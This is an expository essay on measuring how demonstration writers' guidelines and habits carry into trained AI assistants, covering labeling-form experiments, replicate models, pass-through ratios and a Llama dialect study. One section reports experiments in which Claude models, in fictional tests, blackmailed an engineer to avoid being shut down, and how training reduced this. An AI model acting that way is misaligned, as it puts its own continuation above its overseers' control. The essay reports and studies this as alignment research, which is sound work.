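The exceptions included the length of the interview, so a guideline that leaves more to the writer may also make writers differ more in the length of their answers. Mittereder, Durow and colleagues (2018) also found in *Interviewer-respondent interactions in conversational and standardized interviewing* that conversational interviewers seemed to clarify questions when nobody was confused. A writer who understands the purpose of a rule may similarly apply it where it is not needed.

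*The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* (Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 490 Americans in which clarification improved the quality of answers about opinions as much as answers about facts. This is encouraging for guidelines on advice and controversial topics, but the interviewers only explained what the questions meant, and a demonstration writer also has to write the opinion or advice.

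### The cost of a strict guideline

A strict guideline makes writers more alike, but any mistake in it reaches every demonstration. For a trait such as hedging, we can compare these effects with the expected squared distance between the dataset's average and the developer's target. Ignoring the small contribution from variation within each writer's work, this is roughly

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{k},$$

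where $b$ is the bias that all writers share, $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between writers and $k$ is the number of writers.

Suppose a strict guideline reduces the variance between writers from 1.0 to 0.2, but a badly chosen phrase in it makes writers add an average of 0.5 hedges too many. A looser guideline leaves the variance at 1.0 but has a bias of only 0.1. With two writers, the strict guideline gives a mean squared error of 0.35, compared with 0.51 for the looser one. Adding writers doesn't reduce the bias, so the looser guideline does far better with 40 writers, at 0.035 compared with 0.255.

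A correct strict guideline is at least as good as a loose one with any number of writers, but it is hard to know whether it is correct. If it is wrong, the writers may all make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like good quality control. When writers following a loose guideline disagree about a prompt, their disagreement shows a gap in the instructions. The developer could first try a loose version on a small random group, look for prompts where writers disagree, and then write strict rules only for those.

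Even strict instructions rarely produce complete uniformity. Conrad and Schober cite one survey organization whose interviewers departed from strict technique 20 percent of the time on average, and another where the figure ranged from 4 to 36 percent depending on the question. Olson and colleagues note that organizations differ greatly in how they train and monitor "standardized" interviewers. A developer should measure how closely writers follow a strict guideline before attributing any result to it.

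### The layout of a labeling form

Most evidence that instructions affect trained models comes from labeling. Christoph Kern's experiment on offensive tweets, mentioned earlier, was a split-ballot experiment with five versions of a form instead of two. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 Americans to the versions and collected three labels for each of 3,000 tweets under each version. All five versions defined hate speech and offensive language the same way and differed only in the layout and order of the questions.

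| Version of the form | Marked offensive | Marked hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

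When people went through all the tweets twice, once for each label, they applied the second label less often than people who had started with it. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue lowered the quality of the second round. A writer who checks every answer against a long list of rules may give less attention to the last ones, so a developer should vary the order of the rules between writers.

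The researchers then trained the language model BERT on the labels from each version of the form, ten times with different random seeds. For hate speech, the majority labels from different versions agreed only moderately, with scores from 0.48 to 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trained models' predictions agreed more closely, with scores from 0.75 to 0.84, so training seems to have reduced some of the disagreement. Models also did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from the others.

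Some of the disagreement probably had nothing to do with the form, because two groups using the same version would also disagree, especially with only three labels per tweet. The experiment did not include two groups using the same version. Repeating the training with new random seeds shows how much the training process varies, but not how much the labels would have differed with other people. A similar test of writing guidelines should give each version to at least two separate groups of writers.

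### Writers copy the examples

Examples in a guideline can affect demonstrations more directly than rules do. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets for testing language models, most of them made up of questions written by crowdworkers. For each dataset, they found the most common word pattern in the examples given to the crowdworkers and counted how often it appeared in those examples and in the collected items. On average, 73 percent of the examples and about 61 percent of the collected items shared the pattern. In Quoref, a set of questions about who or what a passage refers to, about 36 percent of the examples and about 59 percent of the collected questions asked for a name in the same way.

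These figures do not prove copying, because the task itself may call for certain phrases, such as "how long" in a question about an event's duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore ran a small test in which ten people wrote questions from instructions with or without examples. The share of duration questions that used "how long" was 38 percent without examples and 68 percent with them. For the Quoref task, the share asking for a name rose from 8 to 32 percent. With examples, the number of distinct patterns also fell from ten to four for duration and from nine to five for Quoref. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the results suggest that both the task and the examples contributed.

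When the researchers trained the language model T5 only on items that followed the copied patterns, it did worse on items that didn't. On the six datasets where they tested two sizes of T5, the average gap was 8.6 points on the F1 accuracy score for the smaller model and 4.4 for the larger. Part of the gap may arise because questions outside the patterns were harder, since smaller gaps usually remained after training on all the data. Larger models may be less sensitive to repeated phrasing, but BART, another language model, improved much less with size.

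Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random sample from a growing pool of varied examples. For demonstration writers, this would turn a bias they all share into variation between writers. An odd phrase in an example can spread through the whole dataset if all 40 writers see the same three examples. If each writer instead sees three drawn at random from a pool of 60, each example reaches about two writers. The investigator can also compare writers who saw examples with a certain feature, such as a bulleted list, with those who did not.

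### Two routes from the guideline to the assistant

In the discussion so far, the guideline affects the assistant only through what writers do with it. Some developers also train models on text about the guideline itself. For example, Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) in training. The document sets out how the company wants its Claude assistants to behave, and Anthropic describes it as written primarily for Claude.

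This adds a second route. If $\delta$ is the direct effect of training on text about an instruction, the earlier formula becomes

$$\frac{\Delta A}{\Delta G} \approx \frac{\Delta D}{\Delta G} \times \frac{\Delta A}{\Delta D} + \delta.$$

Suppose a new instruction raises hedging by 0.8 in the demonstrations and by 0.7 in the assistant. If the developer did not train the assistant on the guideline itself, the pass-through ratio is 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. But if training on the guideline accounts for 0.3 of that 0.7, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. To separate the effect of the demonstrations from the effect of training on the guideline, the developer can reuse the two-by-two design for training. It trains models on all four combinations of demonstrations written under the old or new guideline and text about the old or new guideline.

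Reviewers can correct a demonstration that follows a bad rule, but when a model trains directly on the guidelines, the rule stays in its training text.

### Demonstrations that explain themselves

A reason in the guideline can help a writer choose the right answer without appearing in the answer, in which case the model is trained only on the choice. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic suggesting that what the answer says about its reasons matters a great deal.

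The researchers wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional tests where the model could pursue a goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They had Claude write about 10,000 demonstrations for similar situations and kept only those where it did not take the unethical option. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these demonstrations reduced its average rate of misbehavior across three tests from 22 to 15 percent.

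They then generated new demonstrations with added instructions, such as to think carefully, be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned only from the answers. This is close to a split-ballot experiment on a guideline, with a language model as the writer. The new demonstrations discussed ethics more often instead of ignoring the unethical option. The best set of instructions reduced misbehavior to about 3 percent, and a larger dataset made the same way reduced it to about 1 percent. Results were similar when the researchers repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 demonstrations in each dataset.

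In the next dataset, which was less similar to the tests, users faced the dilemmas and Claude advised them. Its 3 million tokens achieved the same result as the larger dataset's roughly 85 million. In the last and most important step of making it, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent, barely below the original 22 percent. If human reviewers have a similar influence, a developer that tests only its instructions to writers could miss much of the guideline's effect.

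Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behavior can work better than demonstrating the behavior alone. The experiments support this, but they do not isolate the effect of the stated reasons, because the added instructions also encouraged transparency and deference, and the rewriting step could have improved the advice itself. A cleaner test would keep each answer's decision and length the same and vary only whether the explanation gives an ethical reason, a practical reason or irrelevant detail.

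### Training on documents about the guideline

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents that language models had written about Claude's constitution, along with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They then trained the models on a small set of general conversations. With a large, carefully constructed set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though none of them targeted the blackmail test.

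The format also mattered. The researchers turned the documents into conversations in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude replies with the same information. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better than models trained on the conversations. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas conversations mostly teach them how to behave. A model trained on the conversations might learn that the assistant tends to make up answers about itself.

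A model can recite a guideline without following it. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to do better on the blackmail test, so they had probably learned more than the words. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This suggests the models had learned some of the constitution as facts about a character called Claude without fully adopting them as their own.

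The fall from 65 to 19 percent does not show how much the constitution's wording matters. Adding about 12,000 of the stories cut misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the earlier documents alone, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked. To measure the effect of one rule, a developer could write two sets of documents that differ only in that rule, train a model on each, and compare the models on questions where the rule makes a difference.

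## Training several models to measure what passes through

Counting the hedges in a set of demonstrations does not show how often the trained assistant will hedge. If 20 percent of the demonstrations contain a hedging phrase, the assistant may hedge in 5 percent of its answers or in 40 percent. Even if it hedges in 20 percent, it may do so on every subject or, as in the earlier example of children's medicines, mostly on one.

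Researchers have seen training both shrink and exaggerate differences. When Kern and colleagues trained models on labels from different versions of a form, the models' hate speech predictions agreed more closely than the labels had. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared how often women appear alongside various occupations in the training text of OLMo 7B, an open base model, and in the model's output. Women were underrepresented in the training text and even more so in the output. An SFT version of OLMo showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

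Exaggeration seems to be rare in SFT. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained new models on their predecessors' answers. The traits mostly persisted or faded. In one of the few cases where optimism grew, it faded when the researchers used 26 examples instead of 24 to create the trait. They also repeated the later training ten times with new random seeds, which determine chance elements such as the order of the examples. None of these repeats reproduced the growth in optimism, though five of ten reproduced the growth in sycophancy.

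### How much models vary by chance

Because of this randomness, one trained model counts as a single observation, however many answers it gives. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the random seed. If a developer trained one such model on each of two writers' work and found a gap of 0.09 between their scores, chance alone could explain it.

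Some traits vary much more than others between training runs that differ only in their seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three such runs of a 35-billion-parameter model. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in the study. The share of answers that left out a required final line ranged from 3 to 41 percent. But all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, and the length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. A developer therefore has to measure chance variation separately for each trait. Three runs give only a rough estimate of it, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the standard deviation in accuracy was 2.3 to 27.7 points.

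### One model for each group of writers

Mahalanobis compared his interviewers by having each produce a separate estimate of the same conditions. A developer can make a similar comparison by dividing its writers at random into groups, training a model on each group's demonstrations, and repeating the training with several seeds. The base model, the number of demonstrations and the training settings are the same for every model. The developer then gives every model the same prompts, none of which appeared in training, and measures the trait in the answers. Some of these prompts should cover subjects that the demonstrations did not.

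The eight blocks of five writers in the earlier layout could serve as the groups, but each block answered a different set of prompts. One block may have received more alarming medical questions by chance, which could make its model hedge more. Ideally, every group would answer the same prompts, much as Kern and colleagues collected labels for the same tweets with every version of their form. If it is too late for that, the developer can redivide the existing demonstrations at random, ignoring who wrote them, and train a second set of models. If these models differ from one another as much as the original ones did, the grouping by writer made little difference.

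The closest published experiments do not vary the demonstration writers. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds per combination, and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent death rate. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a measure of how distinct groups are, with a maximum of 1, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014.

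All three scores are low, so even the base model left much of the variation unexplained. Still, the result suggests that a writer effect measured with one base model may not hold for another. This caution probably applies less to traits such as answer length, which demonstrations show directly, than to biases that nobody meant to teach.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained separate models for different groups of people, but used ratings of answers and preference optimization instead of demonstrations. They repeated each comparison with seven models. Women rated the answers as more toxic than men did, and models trained on women's ratings were less toxic. Liberals rated the answers as less emotionally aware than conservatives did, and models trained on liberals' ratings were more emotionally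 aware. In both cases, models trained on the stricter group's ratings did better on the quality being rated.

The effect of ratings can therefore be opposite in direction to the ratings. Demonstrations are easier to interpret, because an investigator can count hedges the same way in both the demonstrations and the assistant's answers. But as with the labeling forms, a developer would also need to train models on demonstrations from two random groups of women to tell whether a gap between women and men reflects gender or just the particular people involved.

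### Estimating the variance due to writers

Let $S$ be the number of seeds per group. If the developer averages each group's models, the variance of those averages contains the variance due to writers plus a share of the variance due to seeds. The estimate for writers is therefore

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{writers}} = s^2_{\text{means}} - \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S},$$

where $s^2_{\text{means}}$ is the variance of the group averages and $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance between models trained on the same group's demonstrations.

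In an invented experiment with 8 groups and 3 seeds, the developer trains 24 models and records the share of answers in which each one hedges. The variance of the eight group averages is 0.0016, and the seed variance is 0.0012. The estimate for writers is

$$0.0016 - \frac{0.0012}{3} = 0.0012.$$

The square root of the variance due to the writers is about 0.035, so the choice of five writers would typically move the assistant's hedging rate about 3.5 percentage points from the average. The choice of seed would move it just as much. With only one seed per group, the variance between the eight models would have been about 0.0024, and the developer could not have known that half of it came from the seeds.

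Eight groups are enough to show that the writers matter in this example, but too few to estimate how much. A 95 percent confidence interval for the writer variance runs from 0.08 to 5.7 times the seed variance. Biemer and Stokes had the same difficulty with small numbers of interviewers.

Adding groups usually helps more than adding seeds. With 24 models and equal writer and seed variances, the standard error of the estimated writer variance is about 67 percent of the true writer variance for 12 groups with 2 seeds each, 72 percent for 8 groups with 3 seeds, and 95 percent for 4 groups with 6 seeds. But with more groups, each model learns from fewer demonstrations, which can make the results erratic. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, the rare cases in which a trait grew came from datasets of 30 or 40 answers, while a trait they called "bliss" stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000.

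Part of the seed variance may come from the test itself. If a model hedges about 20 percent of the time and answers 400 prompts once each, random sampling of its answers can add a variance of up to 0.0004, a third of the seed variance in the example. Collecting more answers from each model would reduce that part, but only more training runs can average out the rest.

### The pass-through ratio

The variance shows how much the choice of writers matters, but not how much of a given habit the assistant picks up. The pass-through ratio measures this by dividing the change in the assistant by the change in the demonstrations. Suppose writers with one guideline hedge in 30 percent of their demonstrations and writers with another hedge in 10 percent. Models trained on the two datasets hedge in 22 and 12 percent of their answers. The ratio is

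$$\frac{0.22-0.12}{0.30-0.10} = 0.5,$$

so half of the difference between the datasets reached the assistant. A ratio of 1 would mean that all of it did, and a ratio above 1 would mean that training exaggerated it.

With the same seed variance as before, the standard error of this ratio is about 0.14 with three models per dataset and 0.24 with one. A small difference between the datasets makes the ratio almost useless. If the demonstrations differed by only 2 percentage points, the standard error would be 1.4 even with three models per dataset. The developer should therefore compare datasets that differ strongly in the trait but little in other respects. The guideline experiments in the previous section can provide such datasets, because both groups of writers answer the same prompts.

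Comparing two trained models is better than comparing a trained model with its base model, because training can change a trait in a model even when the data does not express that trait. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model became more or less likely to name particular animals as favorites during fine-tuning on data designed to express no such preference. The probabilities fluctuated more for animals that the model had been more likely to name at the start. A developer with only one set of demonstrations can train a control model on similar text without the trait and use it for the comparison instead of the base model.

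The ratio may also depend on how common the trait already is. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on data with different shares of unsafe images. The results below are for datasets of equal size. The last column divides the change in unsafe outputs from the row above by the change in unsafe training images.

| Unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs | Pass-through ratio |
|---|---|---|
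| 0% | 16.6% | |
| 1% | 20.6% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 26.4% | 0.2 |

Per image, the first few unsafe images had by far the largest effect. The difference between the last two rows is small enough that new seeds might change it, but the overall decline is steep. These models are image generators rather than assistants, and they learned from the images during main training rather than fine-tuning. Even so, a developer should not assume that a ratio measured between 10 and 30 percent also applies between 0 and 1 percent. Testing three or four levels of the trait would show whether the ratio changes.

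The ratio also depends on how the assistant chooses its output. If the share of demonstrations with a bulleted list rises from 40 to 60 percent, an assistant that samples might also use lists 20 percentage points more often, for a ratio of 1. One that always takes the most probable option might go from never using lists to always using them, for a ratio of 5. The developer should test the models with the settings users will get.

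A correlation between training data and existing models does not show what share of the data's slant passes through. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.88 between the political stances in training data and those of models across eight policy issues. A correlation that high could occur whether the models adopted nearly all of the slant in their data or only a tenth of it, as long as the share was consistent. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), which tested models on US Supreme Court cases, found no significant correlation between their political leanings and their post-training data. Neither result comes from changing the data and retraining the model, so other differences between issues or models could have affected both.

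### From small groups to the whole pool

An assistant trained on only five writers changes when a different five replace them. An assistant trained on all 40 writers should be more stable, because the writers' habits partly cancel out. If a model simply averages its writers' habits, the variance for the full pool is the variance for one group divided by the number of groups. In the example, the variance falls from 0.0012 to 0.0012/8, or 0.00015, and the standard deviation falls from 3.5 to 1.2 percentage points.

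Neural networks may not average this way. The full model learns from eight times as many demonstrations, which could strengthen a habit that the small models barely picked up. If the pass-through ratio is twice as high with the larger dataset, the writer variance will be four times as high as the division predicts. A habit may also have to appear in enough demonstrations before the assistant shows it at all. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of training on a subset of data alone does not reliably predict that subset's effect within a larger mixture.

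A developer can check the division by leaving out one group at a time. It trains eight models, each on the other seven groups, and calculates the variance between them, $s^2_{\text{out}}$. With $G$ groups, the jackknife, a standard method in survey statistics, estimates the variance for the full pool as

$$\frac{(G-1)^2}{G}\, s^2_{\text{out}}.$$

Removing one of the eight groups changes a model too little to measure easily. If averaging holds, the eight models will differ with a standard deviation of only 0.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points from the seed. The developer would need 49 seeds for each model, or 392 training runs, just to bring the seed variation in each model's average down to 0.5 points.

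Leaving out half of the writers produces a clearer signal. Models trained on two random halves of the pool would typically differ by about 2.4 points because of their writers. The developer should repeat the comparison with several random splits, since each split provides only one difference. To estimate the variance for the full pool, the developer can average the squared differences, subtract the part due to seed variance, and divide by four.

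Varying the size of the groups tests the averaging assumption more directly. The developer could train models on groups of 5, 10 and 20 writers, using fewer demonstrations from each person in the larger groups to keep the total constant. If the assumption holds, the writer variance will halve each time the group size doubles. A separate test could increase the number of demonstrations per writer to see whether more data strengthens the writers' habits in the model.

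### Cheaper alternatives to retraining

Training dozens of models is expensive. Itzhak and colleagues reduced the cost by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and by training on only 350,000 of the 15 million examples in one of their datasets. Their models achieved at least 85 percent of the original versions' improvement on a knowledge test. But their bias scores, averaged over three seeds, had a correlation with the original models' scores of only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Replicate models trained by a cheaper method may therefore be a poor guide to individual traits in the real assistant.

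In model merging, the developer trains one model for each group of writers, then averages the parameters of any combination of these models to approximate training on those groups together. Eight models give 255 possible combinations with no further training. *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (2024) found that scores from such averages can track how well a model trained on all the data predicts new text. According to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), the approximation works when training changes the parameters only slightly.

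These methods aim to find good mixtures of data, which is easier than measuring the size of a writer effect. *Merge to Mix* (2025) requires only that merged models' scores correlate positively with those of models trained on the mixture. That is enough to choose the best mixture, but a merged model could rank the mixtures correctly and still show only half of the true writer effect. Averaging parameters may also hide the kind of interaction between groups that the developer wants to detect. The developer could check how reliable the merged models are by fully training models on a few of the combinations and comparing the results.

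Another approach is to test a model on writers whose work it has never seen. In Geva and colleagues' 2019 experiments with BERT, accuracy fell sharply on OpenBookQA questions from small groups of new writers. Results for other datasets and for individual writers were less consistent. When the researchers held out the most productive OpenBookQA writers one at a time, the effect on accuracy ranged from a 13.5-point drop to an 8.2-point gain, because some people wrote easier questions than others.

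Geva and colleagues also trained BERT with each writer's ID attached to the question, which evidently helped the model predict the answer. Accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 percent on OpenBookQA and from 82.9 to 84.5 percent on MNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6 to 55.3 percent, was not statistically significant.

An assistant's developer could compare its SFT loss on new demonstrations by writers from the training set with its loss on demonstrations by other writers, using the same prompts. A lower loss for the familiar writers would show that the model had learned something about how they write. Replicate models make this easy, since the developer can test each one on every group's unused demonstrations. But this test cannot replace the pass-through ratio, because a model may predict a writer's favorite phrase more accurately and still never use it in its own answers.

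Training-data attribution tries to avoid retraining altogether by estimating how each example affected a finished model. A common tool is the influence function. For a model with parameters $\theta$ trained on $n$ demonstrations, the estimated change in a measurement $f$ after removing demonstration $z$ is

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_z(\theta).$$

Here $f$ could be the log probability of a hedging phrase, and $\ell_z$ is the loss on the demonstration. The gradients $\nabla f$ and $\nabla \ell_z$ show how each responds to small changes in the parameters, and $H$ describes the curvature of the average training loss. Adding up the results for all of a writer's demonstrations gives an estimate of their influence.

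This sum can be misleading when a writer repeats a habit. If 300 demonstrations open with the same phrase, removing one may change almost nothing, because the model can still learn the phrase from the other 299, while removing all 300 may eliminate the habit. Attribution also usually starts from a single trained model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that traditional methods do not properly account for differences between training runs. Their method predicts how the data affects the distribution of results across runs. It can identify examples that change the spread of the results without changing the average, such as one writer's demonstrations that make the amount of hedging depend more on the random seed.

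Developers still need to check attribution methods against retrained models. *dattri* (2024), a software library for comparing these methods, scores each one on how well it predicts the results of training on random subsets of the data. Some methods scored close to zero even for small image classifiers. A developer could use attribution to find writers who seem unusually influential, then retrain without their demonstrations to see whether the assistant changes.

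### When a model judges the answers

The developer also needs to measure the trait in tens of thousands of answers, and usually has a language model judge them, which introduces errors of its own. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) uses a mixed model to divide up this uncertainty, which he calls "total evaluation error". The name comes from total survey error, a framework in which researchers treat every stage of a survey as a possible source of error.

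Messing applied the method to 141 answers from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with three language models as judges. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average score. Disagreements between judges about particular answers added 16.7 percent, and judges' different reactions to the wording of their instructions added 12.4 percent. The wording itself contributed less than 0.5 percent. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost.

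These shares depend on the task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance, and the wording of the instructions for 2.7 percent. But Messing had excluded a version of the instructions that led to many cut-off answers because it didn't tell models to answer with a letter. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70 percent.

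Collecting more answers does not correct a judge's errors. Messing also analyzed Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, and calculated 95 percent confidence intervals from a single judge and a single set of instructions. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the average result for all judges and instructions only 78 percent of the time, because the larger sample narrowed them but left them centered on one judge's opinion.

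For replicate models, a judge's general strictness matters less than these figures suggest. If the same judge scores every model and its strictness adds the same amount to every score, the differences between groups don't change. A more serious problem arises if the judge reacts differently to different groups' styles. For example, a judge that mistakes long answers for cautious ones will overrate the hedging of models trained on wordy writers. This error will affect every seed in the group, so subtracting the seed variance will not remove it, and it will look like a writer effect. Messing's analysis does not separate out this kind of interaction between judge and model.

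The developer can check for the problem by calculating the writer variance for each of several judges. It should also have people count the hedges in a random sample of each group's answers, without knowing which model wrote them. If all the judges make the same mistake, only the human counts will reveal it.

The pass-through ratio also requires measuring the demonstrations and the answers the same way. Suppose people find every hedge in the demonstrations, but a language model finds only 80 percent of the hedged answers. The measured difference between the models in the earlier example would shrink from 10 to 8 percentage points, and the ratio would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. If a judge missed the same share in both, the ratio would stay at 0.5.

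## Evidence that assistants take on writers' style

Fine-tuning can change a model's style with very little data. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) found that about 100 example answers were enough to make models reply in the researchers' chosen conversational tone more than 90 percent of the time. It is harder to find out whether assistants also pick up habits that nobody chose, such as the demonstration writers' dialect. No developer appears to have published replicate models trained on demonstrations from different groups of writers, so outside researchers have had to look for traces of the writers in finished models.

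### A natural experiment with Llama

*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) looked for signs of Nigerian English in two of Meta's models. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 a year later. In March 2024, between the two releases, Scale AI's annotation platform Remotasks cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan. If Nigerians helped to train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, only Llama 2 should have moved towards Nigerian English when Meta turned it into an assistant.

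Chooi gave the base and assistant versions of both models the same prompts. The answers were then compared with about 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and 7 million words of written US English. The comparison used pairs of neighboring words, such as "it is". Let $P(b)$ and $Q(b)$ be the relative frequencies of word pair $b$ in two collections of text, and let $M(b)$ be the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon distance is

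$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_b P(b)\log_2\frac{P(b)}{M(b)}+\tfrac12\sum_b Q(b)\log_2\frac{Q(b)}{M(b)}}.$$

It is 0 if every pair is equally common in both collections and 1 if they have no pairs in common.

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, assistant | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
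| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, assistant | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

A larger number in the last column means that a model is closer to Nigerian English relative to US English. The two base models have the same score. Assistant training raised the score for Llama 2 and lowered it for Llama 3.1. The difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

$$(0.0182-0.0149)-(0.0133-0.0149)=0.0049.$$

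This is the direction Chooi expected if Nigerian annotators had influenced Llama 2. But in absolute terms, Llama 2 moved away from both kinds of English, though less from the Nigerian texts (0.0033) than from the US ones (0.0066). Llama 3.1 moved much further from both than Llama 2 did.

Chooi then looked for the word pairs behind the shift. Chooi scored each pair by multiplying how much more common it was in Nigerian than in US English by how much more its frequency rose during Llama 2's assistant training than during Llama 3.1's. The ten pairs most typical of Nigerian English and Llama 2 included "it is" and "is not", while the ten most typical of US English and Llama 3.1 included "it's a" and "it's not". Chooi connects this difference with research describing formal English as a mark of education in Nigeria, where most people learn the language at school. However, Chooi also cites a study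 in which 87 percent of students at a Nigerian college used contractions in their writing.

Chooi argues that a general drift towards formality cannot explain the result, because Llama 3.1 moved towards contractions. But the scores only compare the two models' changes, so they don't show that Llama 3.1 came to use more contractions. They would look the same if assistant training had reduced contractions in both models, but more in Llama 2. Counting the contractions in all four sets of answers would show which happened.

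### Testing the natural experiment

The 0.0049 has no standard error. Any two assistants that Meta trained a year apart would probably differ somewhat in how closely they resemble two collections of text. We cannot estimate how large such differences usually are from one model on each side of the comparison. Testing the other sizes that Meta released of each model would add little, because they presumably learned from the same annotators.

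Testing other varieties of English could provide a rough comparison without any new training. Chooi suggests Kenyan and Philippine English, because Remotasks cut off Kenya but not the Philippines. If annotators caused the shift, Llama 2 should also have moved towards Kenyan English relative to Llama 3.1, but not towards Philippine English. Repeating the calculation for varieties that few annotators speak, such as New Zealand English, would show how often a shift of 0.0049 appears when annotators cannot be the cause.

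The Nigerian annotators' involvement is also an inference. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, which many AI companies hired and in which Meta later bought a 49 percent stake. The Nigerian share of either model's data is unknown. Llama 3.1 came out four and a half months after the cutoff, so Meta could have trained it partly on Nigerian work from before March. Without both shares, no one can calculate a pass-through ratio, because a shift of 0.0049 would suggest a much weaker influence if the Nigerian share fell from 50 percent to zero than if it fell from 10 to 5 percent.

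A difference-in-differences assumes that the two models would have changed equally if their annotators had been the same. But Meta also changed other parts of the training. It used reinforcement learning for Llama 2 and direct preference optimization for Llama 3.1, and Chooi notes that the demonstrations may have differed for reasons unrelated to who wrote them. Such changes can have a large effect on style. According to *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, the model Chooi used, writes about one em dash per 2,000 words in its base version and none in its assistant version. A dialect seems unlikely to have caused this difference.

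Chooi acknowledges that the two collections of human text differ in subject and genre as well as dialect. "I was" and "and then", both on the US list, are typical of stories. Even the base models were closer to the Nigerian texts, although they were trained mostly on internet text in which US English predominates. The measure therefore probably reflects genre as well as dialect, so an assistant that writes more like an essayist could appear more Nigerian.

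Even if Nigerian annotators did cause the shift, the experiment can't show whether they did so by writing formal demonstrations or by giving formal answers higher ratings.

### Too few "delves"

In April 2024, the Guardian journalist Alex Hern suggested that ChatGPT overused "delve" because African workers had helped train it and the word was common in Nigerian business English. Ugwuanyi (2026) checked this against a large collection of online news in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*. "Delve into" was most frequent in several Asian varieties, including Malaysian and Indian English, and Nigeria was not among the top countries. Annotators may not write like journalists, but the result weakens Hern's explanation. Ugwuanyi also cites a study of annotators in six countries who felt constrained by strict instructions based on Western norms,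 which tended to remove their own English from their work. Such instructions would reduce the effect of dialect before training began.

Chooi counted the word pairs that contained "delve":

| Text | Pairs with "delve" | All pairs | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 5 | 400,782 | 1.2 |
| US English | 22 | 7,004,385 | 0.3 |
| Llama 2, base | 1 | 256,597 | 0.4 |
| Llama 2, assistant | 7 | 223,695 | 3.1 |
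| Llama 3.1, base | 2 | 243,634 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1, assistant | 12 | 243,718 | 4.9 |

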